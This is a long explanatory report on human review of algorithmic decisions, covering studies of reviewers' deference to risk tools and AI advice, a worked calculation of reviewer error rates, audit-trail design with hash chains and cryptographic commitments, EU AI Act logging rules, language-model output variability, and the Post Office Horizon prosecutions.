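To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. Participants also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.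 The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more money. The researchers randomly assigned 460 people to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

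Participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, but followed neither very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

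The advice still changed whom participants chose. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. So reviewers can ignore a system most of the time and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of choices.

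The warning is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias. These participants knew that their system took gender into account, and its advice still affected them. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. However, choosing between short profiles for a few euros is very different from hiring someone, and participants doubted that an AI could grade an interview at all. In a real job they might trust a system more, or have better grounds for rejecting it.

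### The Dane County trial

Courts provide a more realistic test. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the assessment in all 1,891 cases but gave it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random.

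This is how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendation in the 943 cases where the judge did not see it:

| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

And these are the 948 cases where the judge did see it:

| Judge's decision | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
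|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing it (first table) and in 75.5 per cent when shown it (second table), so seeing the tool raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who had only the second table might wrongly conclude that the judge followed the tool three quarters of the time. The VioGén figure has no baseline showing how often reviewers would have agreed with the tool without seeing it.

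It was hard to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe the mistake when the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. A mistake is visible only when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups, because the number of people who would behave well if released without bail should be about the same in each. Suppose that number is 80 of every 100. If the judge releases 60 of those 80 in one group and 62 in the other, then 20 people in the first group and 18 in the second faced unnecessary bail. Nobody knows the real total, but the difference of two would be the same whatever it was.

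Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for any of the three risks. Neither wrongful releases nor unnecessary bail fell significantly, and seeing the recommendation did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing when to depart from it. The overall use of cash bail also hardly changed, at about 25 per cent in the first table and 26 per cent in the second.

But the judge did protect some people from unnecessary bail. Used on its own, the tool would have required cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the researchers estimate that it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, with or without its advice. This limits Green's argument, because a court that followed the recommendation automatically would probably have done worse, although the judge did just as well without the tool.

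Whether the judge or the tool decides better also depends on how much each kind of error matters. For new violent crime, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63, so the comparison would be inconclusive for someone who cares much more about attendance than about unnecessary bail.

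The analysis covers one county and only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result. Even so, it is more informative than most earlier evidence because it comes from what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe as the first randomised field trial of how algorithmic risk assessment affects judges.

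### Which overrides help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most, that judges often override them, and that there is little sign of judges relying on them too much. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but its authors considered more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias. Most of the research covers a few American tools, and the review was not exhaustive.

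Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and used the tool less over time. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. In a tentative simulation, always following the advice reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending.

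Leniency towards young defendants may be justified. Youth raises a person's predicted risk, but many judges also think it reduces how much punishment they deserve. A risk tool doesn't assess deserved punishment, so the reoffending rate is the wrong measure of such an override. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain them. Both patterns would look the same in a simple count of how often judges departed from the tool.

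Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also covered in the review, compared 62 bail judges to find out which ones improve on an algorithm. Courts had assigned cases to the judges at random, and some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but the better judges picked out the useful part. With so few judges, this comparison of the two groups is suggestive at best.

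Other evidence is also mixed. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Another hotline study, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that workers' judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation from 20 to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

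### Why some reviewers defer and others don't

The radiologists followed bad advice, while the Dane County judge rejected the tool's advice in about a quarter of cases. This is probably partly because the judge had more information besides the advice. A radiologist and an AI system read the same image, so if it looks ambiguous, she has no other evidence to rely on. A judge has the police report, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant in the room, and has usually formed a view that a score of four out of six won't change.

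Lee and colleagues' own experiment fits this explanation. It took place at a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score for each applicant. Two scoring models were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used the score only to set priorities and flag files, never as a cut-off.

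A reviewer's freedom to overrule the machine also depends on their position in the organisation. A judge can ignore a risk score without anyone's permission. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally change the category, but they were overworked and had little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

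The findings on deference and on frequent overrides can both be right because they describe different people in different jobs. Neither shows whether the reviewers are accurate. Reviewers who defer leave the system's errors in place, but those who often override it may replace its errors with their own. Reviewers improve on the system only if they override it mostly when it is wrong.

### A calculation with 1,000 recommendations

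Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, or 20, and misses the other 30. She also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 950 right ones, or about 48. Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to about 78.

The reviewer leaves 95 per cent of the good recommendations alone and catches a substantial share of the bad ones. But there are 19 good recommendations for every bad one, so the 5 per cent she wrongly overturns outnumber the bad ones she catches. To break even while catching 40 per cent of the bad ones, she would have to overturn no more than about 2 per cent of the good ones.

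In general, if W of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she catches a share c of those and wrongly overturns a share o of the rest, the errors after review are:

W × (1 − c) + (1,000 − W) × o

The same reviewer has a different effect on a worse system:

| Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed | Right ones overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| 111 | 44 | 67 | 44 | 111 |
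| 300 | 120 | 180 | 35 | 215 |

The reviewer does more good than harm only when the system makes more than about 111 wrong recommendations. This gives some support to Green's worry about legitimacy. Review at this level of skill is most useful for a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and an agency probably shouldn't be using such a system for important decisions.

The calculation counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Suppose the recommendations are all refusals of a benefit, and the reviewer overturns them for 20 people who were entitled to it and about 48 who were not. If one wrongful refusal does as much harm as three wrongful payments, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 150 wrongful payments to about 138, so the review is worth having. The review reduces total harm only if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful payment.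 An agency that defends its human review on these grounds should state the ratio it is assuming.

A second reviewer can reduce errors. If two equally skilled people examine each case separately, make independent judgements and change the outcome only when both think it is wrong, they catch 16 per cent of the bad recommendations (40 per cent of 40 per cent) and overturn only 0.25 per cent of the good ones. Errors fall from 50 to about 44. Real reviewers who see the same file will tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual benefit would be smaller, and the second reviewer adds a salary. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification instead lets either person stop the deployer from acting on a match, because both must confirm it. With the same figures, the pair would block 64 per cent of the bad recommendations but also nearly 10 per cent of the good ones, and errors would rise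 from 50 to about 111. That can still be the right rule if acting on a false match does much more harm than missing a true one.

### Conditions for effective review

The EDPS adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a practical way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the authority to override it and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds, among other things, that the reviewer needs enough time and training. All of these conditions seem reasonable, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

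Information from outside the system seems to matter most. Lund cannot tell from Joan Pereira's score of 580 that Fenwick's record on her is false. He would need to see the missed payment listed, and something to compare it with, such as her bank statements. The studies of bail judges and hotline workers suggest that people with such information sometimes use it well. The evidence is mixed on whether it also helps to explain how the system reached its output. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple, and another in which they increased it. Lund would learn from an accurate explanation of Pereira's score that a missed payment lowered it by 40 points, which might make the score more convincing to him.

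Most of the evidence on reviewers' authority to overrule the machine comes from cases like Poland's, where they lacked it in practice. Reviewers who have formal authority may also not use it if they expect trouble for doing so. Lund, for example, would have to explain any loan that goes bad after he overrides the score, but he probably wouldn't have to explain a refusal.

Organisations often automate in order to decide faster, so they can easily neglect to give reviewers enough time. Reviewers cannot check a bank statement in 20 seconds, but giving them 20 minutes doesn't guarantee that they will check it. Studies of aviation suggest that time pressure makes automation bias worse, though there is less direct evidence that more time improves review.

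Reviewers often don't learn whether their decisions were right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment complained that they could not judge the AI or themselves without knowing how their choices turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well in one experiment where they learned immediately whether they were right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. Lund will find out if someone he lends to defaults, but never whether someone he refused would have repaid. Over the years he might well conclude that it is safer to agree with a refusal than to override it.

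Organisations can also take two cheaper measures. The EDPS reports research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, which a general warning is unlikely to do. It also suggests asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's output, as some radiology departments do. This gives the organisation a baseline like the one in Dane County. If Lund writes "approve" on Pereira's file and changes it to "refuse" after seeing the score of 580, the bank can tell that the score changed the decision.

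### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports can measure whether screeners are paying attention by using Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether he found or missed the item. People stop looking carefully when errors are rare, and the method addresses this weakness of human review.

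Tolland could do something similar by adding invented applications to Lund's queue, with documents that contradict the credit file, and counting how often he notices. If he catches 40 out of 100, his true rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. Margaret Teale, who answers for the bank's use of the score, could then give a regulator that estimate instead of an assurance that a person looks at every file.

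The test would also have to include files with correct recommendations. If the bank counted only the planted errors, Lund could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation, and the calculation above shows how much damage a small rate of mistaken overrides can do. Planting too many errors could also lead to mistaken overrides, because Lund would learn to expect errors more often than they really occur.

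Good test files would also be difficult to write, because a decision such as whether to lend to someone with an irregular income may not have a definite right answer, as a planted knife does. The method therefore suits factual mistakes, such as a false missed payment or averaged income that never existed, better than questions of discretion. It also cannot measure whether Lund would notice a kind of failure that nobody at the bank has thought of.

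Green would go further and require evidence before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify in writing why the decision needs an algorithm, and show that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the system until it received approval. This demanding standard would have ruled out the tool in Dane County on the interim results, since it did not improve the judge's decisions.

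The trial at least shows that collecting such evidence is possible. Tolland could hide the score from Lund in a random half of the cases close to the cut-off and compare how many of his borrowers repay with and without it. Tolland would face the same gap in the data, because it would never learn whether the people Lund refused would have repaid, but it could get around this gap with the same comparison between the two groups.

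## What an audit trail has to record

An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision and who took part. Tolland Bank can count the planted errors that Peter Lund catches only if it records what he saw and did. Joan Pereira depends on the same records, because anyone investigating why the bank refused her will have to work from whatever it kept.

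Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system and records *about* it. Records from a system are logs of what it did, such as the file it read, the score it produced and the time. Records about it are documents on why the organisation bought it, how the developer tested it and who approved it. An investigator needs both, because logs can show that a missed payment lowered Pereira's score by 40 points, but only Marsh's development papers can show why the deduction is 40 points and not 20. Documents also tend to describe what is supposed to happen. Tolland's manual may require loan officers to study every file below 600, while the log shows that Lund closed Pereira's after 40 seconds.

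### Reviewability, stage by stage

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly examines whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and avoided bias, rather than whether the outcome was right. Judges can do this without knowing how the official's mind works, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can often examine an automated decision without knowing how the model works internally. They divide the process into four stages.

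Commissioning covers everything that brings a system into existence. Managers should record the problem they wanted to solve, any assessment of the risks, and what they bought on what terms. At Tolland, this would include the minutes of the meeting where the cut-off was set at 600 and the contract with Fenwick. The contract is important because a bank with no right to demand information from its supplier will be unable to answer some questions, however extensive its own logs are.

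When building a model, developers should record where the data came from, how they filled gaps in it, which variables they chose, which methods they tried and rejected, and how they tested the result. They should also record how they defined success. The dispute over COMPAS risk scores involved two measures of fairness. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score, yet among defendants with the same score, similar shares of both groups reoffended. A reviewer needs to know which measure the developer chose and why.

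The third stage, decision-making, runs from putting the system into service to the consequences of each decision. The records should cover the inputs and outputs, what appeared on the user's screen, anything people typed in, and what followed, such as a letter or a later quality check. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

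Investigation covers audits, complaints and disclosures. An organisation should record who examined the system, what they found, what the organisation changed as a result, and what information it released and to whom. It should also record who has viewed the logs, since they contain sensitive information.

Recording everything would be expensive. Cobbe and colleagues instead want information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for it. This is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because an organisation has to guess what someone will ask after a failure it has not foreseen. The framework leaves the exact fields to each sector.

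### The fields needed to reconstruct Pereira's refusal

Suppose a lender refused an applicant on 3 March and she complains to an ombudsman in October. By then the credit bureau may have corrected her file, the model's developer may have released a new version, and the lender may have changed its cut-off. The investigator therefore needs the file, model and cut-off as they stood on 3 March.

| Field | Entry for Pereira | What becomes impossible without it |
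|---|---|---|
| Input values, with source and time | One missed payment, reported by a phone company; file fetched at 10:12 | Finding the false entry and the company that supplied it |
| Model version | Marsh 4.2 | Recalculating the score without the false entry |
| Score | 580 | Checking that Tolland used the score Fenwick calculated |
| Cut-off in force | 600 | Knowing whether the correct score would have been enough |
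| Reviewer | Peter Lund; file open for 40 seconds | Asking the person who handled the case what he considered |
| Override | None | Comparing her with low scorers who got a loan |
| Reason | "Score below cut-off" | Learning whether anything besides the score counted against her |
| Notice | Letter sent at 14:20, naming the missed payment | Checking whether the bank told her the real reason |

The investigator starts with the input values and finds the missed payment. Pereira says she paid, and her bank statement for that month confirms it. The investigator asks Fenwick to run version 4.2 on the same file without the false entry. The new score is 620, above the cut-off of 600, so the investigator can conclude that the error caused Pereira's score to fall below the cut-off. The audit trail showed the investigator which entry to check, but it took the bank statement to prove that the entry was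 false.

If some fields are missing, the investigator may reach a wrong answer instead of none. Suppose Tolland stored only a link to Fenwick's file. Once Fenwick corrects the file, the link leads to a record that produces 620, and the refusal looks inexplicable. Or suppose nobody recorded the model version, and the current version deducts only 25 points for a missed payment. Running the March file through it gives 595, which doesn't match the 580 in the log, so the investigator looks for a second error that doesn't exist. A missing cut-off could do the most damage, because if Tolland has since raised it to 630, she might conclude that Pereira would have been refused even with the corrected score of 620.

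No single company holds all these fields. Fenwick has the inputs and the model version, while Tolland has the cut-off and the record of everything Lund did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests that companies in this position share stable identifiers and signed references to each other's records. Fenwick could keep the full file and give Tolland a reference number that leads an investigator to the exact version Fenwick scored.

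The entries about Lund are the easiest to neglect, because software doesn't record them automatically when it calculates a score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, since many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The entry "reviewed by P. Lund" is weak evidence of review. The time he spent, the documents he opened and the judgement he recorded before seeing the score would be much better evidence.

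### Detecting changes with a chain of hashes

An organisation that fears blame has a motive to edit its own records. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data by a fixed method, and each entry's hash depends on both its own content and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use a complicated calculation, but a toy version illustrates the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so an agreed starting value, here 1, replaces the previous hash.

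| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score received | 580 | 1 × 7 + 580 = 587 | 587 |
| 2. Cut-off applied | 600 | 587 × 7 + 600 = 4,709 | 709 |
| 3. Refusal sent at 14:20 | 1420 | 709 × 7 + 1,420 = 6,383 | 383 |

After Pereira complains, someone at the bank changes her score to 540 to make the refusal look clear-cut. The first hash should now be 547, but the log has 587, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the forger replaces that hash too, the second hash should be 429, but the log has 709. Correcting the second makes the third wrong, because it should now be 423, not 383.

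The forger can recalculate all three, and the altered chain will then be consistent. He can also delete the last entry, which leaves a shorter chain with no errors. The protection therefore depends on someone outside the bank having a copy of the latest hash. Tolland could send it to a regulator or a timestamping service every evening. If the regulator holds 383 and the chain ends in 423, the regulator can tell that the chain was altered without seeing any customer's data.

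The toy calculation would be useless in practice, because changing 580 to 1,580 leaves the hash at 587. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function with a 64-character output, and nobody has published a way to find two different entries that produce the same output. Their first entry uses "GENESIS" as its starting value.

A hash chain protects an entry only once someone has written it. It would have preserved Fenwick's false missed payment and the false shortfalls in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, just as it would have preserved true entries. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

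### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Even with an unaltered log, Pereira has to trust that Fenwick used the same model for her as for everyone else. Fenwick could settle this by publishing the model, but it would object that competitors would copy it and applicants would game it. *Accountable algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, proposes a way to establish "procedural regularity" without publishing the model. Their summary on the law blog Balkinization, also titled *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), defines this as making decisions "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

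The method relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Its author publishes a value that hides some information, and later cannot claim that the envelope contained anything else. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In Pereira's case they would work together as follows:

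1. Before scoring anyone, Fenwick joins its model to a long random number and publishes the hash of the two. This is its commitment to the model.
2. When it scores Pereira, it publishes similar commitments to her file and her score.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to the committed file, gives the committed score.
4. It privately sends Pereira her file, her score and their random numbers, so that she can check that the commitments are really hers.
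5. If a court later orders Fenwick to disclose the model, the court can check it against the original commitment.

The random number stops people from finding Tolland's cut-off by trial and error. Without it, a rival could hash every whole number from 300 to 850 and see which of the 551 results matched the commitment.

These steps produce audit logs whose integrity the public can verify, according to Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract of a talk on the protocol. The approach would have helped with part of the Loomis case, because Northpointe could have kept its formula secret and still proved that it used the same formula to score Loomis as everyone else. In principle, it could also have proved facts about the formula, such as whether changing only Loomis's sex would change his score.

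But Pereira's refusal would pass the test, because Fenwick applied its announced model to her file as promised, even though the file was wrong. The proof also can't show whether 40 points is a reasonable deduction or 600 a sensible cut-off, and a rule that applies to everyone can still discriminate. Kroll's group didn't expect cryptography to answer such questions. Another abstract, Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, says that the tools prove technical properties and supply evidence so that political, legal or social oversight can address the remaining questions.

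The method also does not work for decisions left to human discretion. If Lund may lend to people who score below 600, nobody can commit in advance to the rule he will follow, so a proof can cover the score but not the final decision. The bank has to record that decision in the ordinary fields for reviewer, override and reason.

### Logging under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system after its release. They must also help deployers monitor its operation.

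The act gives a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The act has no such list for credit scoring, but appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates the general duty into engineering terms, including a log of each output, version numbers for datasets, and records of training experiments. A developer could keep all these records and still leave out half of Pereira's table, because the cut-off, reviewer, override, reason and notice arise at Tolland, outside the scoring system.

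Two further articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26, published on the European Commission's website, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods are subject to other EU and national law, and banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

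Six months is short for many disputes. If Fenwick deleted Pereira's log in September, the ombudsman would have no log to examine in October. People received Robodebt queries about income from years earlier, and Colorado's retention period for automated decisions is three years. "A period that suits the purpose" could mean much longer than six months for a decision that people may still dispute years later, but the act leaves organisations to work that out.

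Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. The draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and privacy. The standards bodies sent it out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That would leave developers about six months before the duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in December 2027. The date may slip, since the bodies missed two earlier deadlines for the high-risk standards as a group, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

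A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will contain much of the technical specification. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard connects this work to the AI Act and its presumption of conformity, under which regulators presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, but neither standard was finished.

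### The conflict with data minimisation

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends. But an audit trail needs detailed data about everyone, because nobody knows in advance who will complain. The log that could clear Pereira is also a second copy of her borrowing history. A thief could steal it, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such logs may interest the police or intelligence agencies.

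Deleting too much also causes problems. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

Ojewale and colleagues would put only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with a pointer to fuller records under stricter access controls. This also makes deletion easier. If Pereira's data were inside the chain, removing it would break every later hash. If the chain contains only a hash of her file mixed with a random number, the company can delete the file and the number, and the chain can still be verified. But an investigator can use the hash only to confirm that a file is the original. If Fenwick has deleted the file, the investigator can't find the missed payment from its hash.

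A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full inputs while a person can still challenge the decision, then delete them but keep the score, versions and outcome for studying the system as a whole. Tolland would also need to limit the log to data that could have affected the result. Accountability does not justify a bank copying an applicant's entire current account into the log just because storage is cheap.

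### Language models and outputs that change

Recalculating Pereira's score works because Marsh's model always gives the same answer for the same file. Systems built on large language models often don't. Suppose Tolland adds one that reads each application and writes Lund a summary with a recommendation. If Tolland reruns it on the same application in October, it may produce a different recommendation from the one Lund saw in March.

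Part of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it chooses each word. At zero it should always choose the most probable word, but the output can still change because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The company also showed that engineers can remove this source of variation, but a bank that rents a model usually can't make the supplier do so.

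Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. They conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. With 16 runs, the true figure for the largest model could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 36 per cent, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the way each supplier runs its servers. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models.

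Deployers of language models have to store the text the model produced. For a conventional score, a company could keep the inputs and the model version and regenerate the output when someone asks. A language model may produce different text when it is rerun, so this approach would lose the evidence. Keeping only a hash of the answer would lose it too, because the text can't be recovered from the hash. The same problem arises with AI-drafted police reports if nobody saves the first draft.

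Ojewale and colleagues would also record a longer list of inputs: the model version, the standing instructions that accompany each request, the temperature and similar settings, the documents the system can look up, and any safety filters. Their trail also includes human decisions, such as an approval, a waiver of a normal control or a formal statement about the data, each with the name of the person responsible and their reasons. An investigator could then see whether Margaret Teale approved the summarising tool before or after it went live. The small software library they built shows that the design is feasible, but not that it improves investigations.

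They also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. With a language model, it is harder to tell whether an error mattered. The investigator could run Pereira's application through the model 100 times with the false missed payment and 100 times without it. If the model recommends refusal 70 times in the first set and 20 in the second, the error probably mattered, but she still can't be certain that it changed the one recommendation Lund read.

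### How staff respond to being recorded

Record-keeping also changes the work it records. Chappidi and colleagues call this accountability capture. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who wrote in the 1990s about companies that reorganised work so that computers could track it. In their survey of 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, 87 per cent said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47 per cent said it kept records by hand.

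Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the recording. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. If the figures had been in a hash chain, it could have exposed this, because each change would have created a new entry. But staff who know they can't edit a figure later may enter a convenient one at the start.

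Some of the resistance is understandable, since 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. If Tolland uses the audit trail to rank its loan officers by speed, Lund has a reason to keep files open when he isn't reviewing them, and the logged time is no longer evidence of review. If the bank uses it to find someone to blame for bad loans, he will write whatever reason is safest. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations might restrict the use of these records to monitor workers, which would probably also make the records more accurate.

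Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes good, and some described colleagues who had become more careful. Only 15 per cent of respondents thought that their organisation was failing to record something it should. At least one misunderstood the law, complaining that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention" of business records, although the GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data.

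These figures are weak evidence about banks or benefits agencies. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied on their own statements that they had worked with algorithmic systems. Most had five years' experience or less. The survey covered many industries in 21 countries, and nobody inspected the records. The 87 per cent figure therefore indicates that automatic logging is common among such respondents' employers, but it does not show that an outsider could use the logs to reconstruct a decision. The account of the altered audit figures comes from one person, so it shows how staff might defeat an audit but not how often they do.

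## Computer records as evidence in criminal cases

Even a complete log doesn't help a defendant who cannot get it. The British Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999, and for about 15 years it used Horizon's figures to prosecute people who ran the branches. Fujitsu, which supplied the system, held logs that could have exposed some of the errors in those figures, but few defendants saw them.

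### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Subpostmasters run most Post Office branches as self-employed contractors. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon had calculated. If there was less cash, the Post Office generally demanded the difference. Subpostmasters could not dispute the figure in Horizon and had to accept it before starting the next period. Some paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not match the cash in the safe, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if no money was missing.

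A fault discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how a shortfall could arise. A subpostmaster moved £8,000 to a part-time branch and scanned the barcode on the bag. The screen did not move on, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later identified 112 similar incidents over five years.

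The Post Office brought about 700 prosecutions itself, and other prosecutors brought the rest. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful cases at over 900, and the public inquiry estimates about 1,000 convictions. Many of these defendants never had a trial. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, had an apparent shortfall of about £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, so no court tested the figure.

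### Why defendants rarely obtained the logs

Fujitsu archived each branch's transactions, recording the time and user for each one. A defence expert could have searched this data for a duplicated receipt or a sale made while the branch was closed. The Dalmellington error would have appeared as four receipts for one bag. Other errors would have been harder to find without Fujitsu's notes on known faults.

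Subpostmasters could print only summary reports for recent weeks. They had to get the full data from the Post Office, which was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Its contract with Fujitsu covered a limited number of extracts a year, and it had to pay for more. English law required the Post Office to follow reasonable lines of inquiry and disclose anything that might help the defence. But it often didn't request the data, or it expected defendants to explain first what was wrong with Horizon, which few could do without the data.

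The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her defence had an expert, but the Post Office supplied logs for only part of the period in question. Around the time of her trial in October 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff were discussing a newly found fault that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody told her lawyers. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

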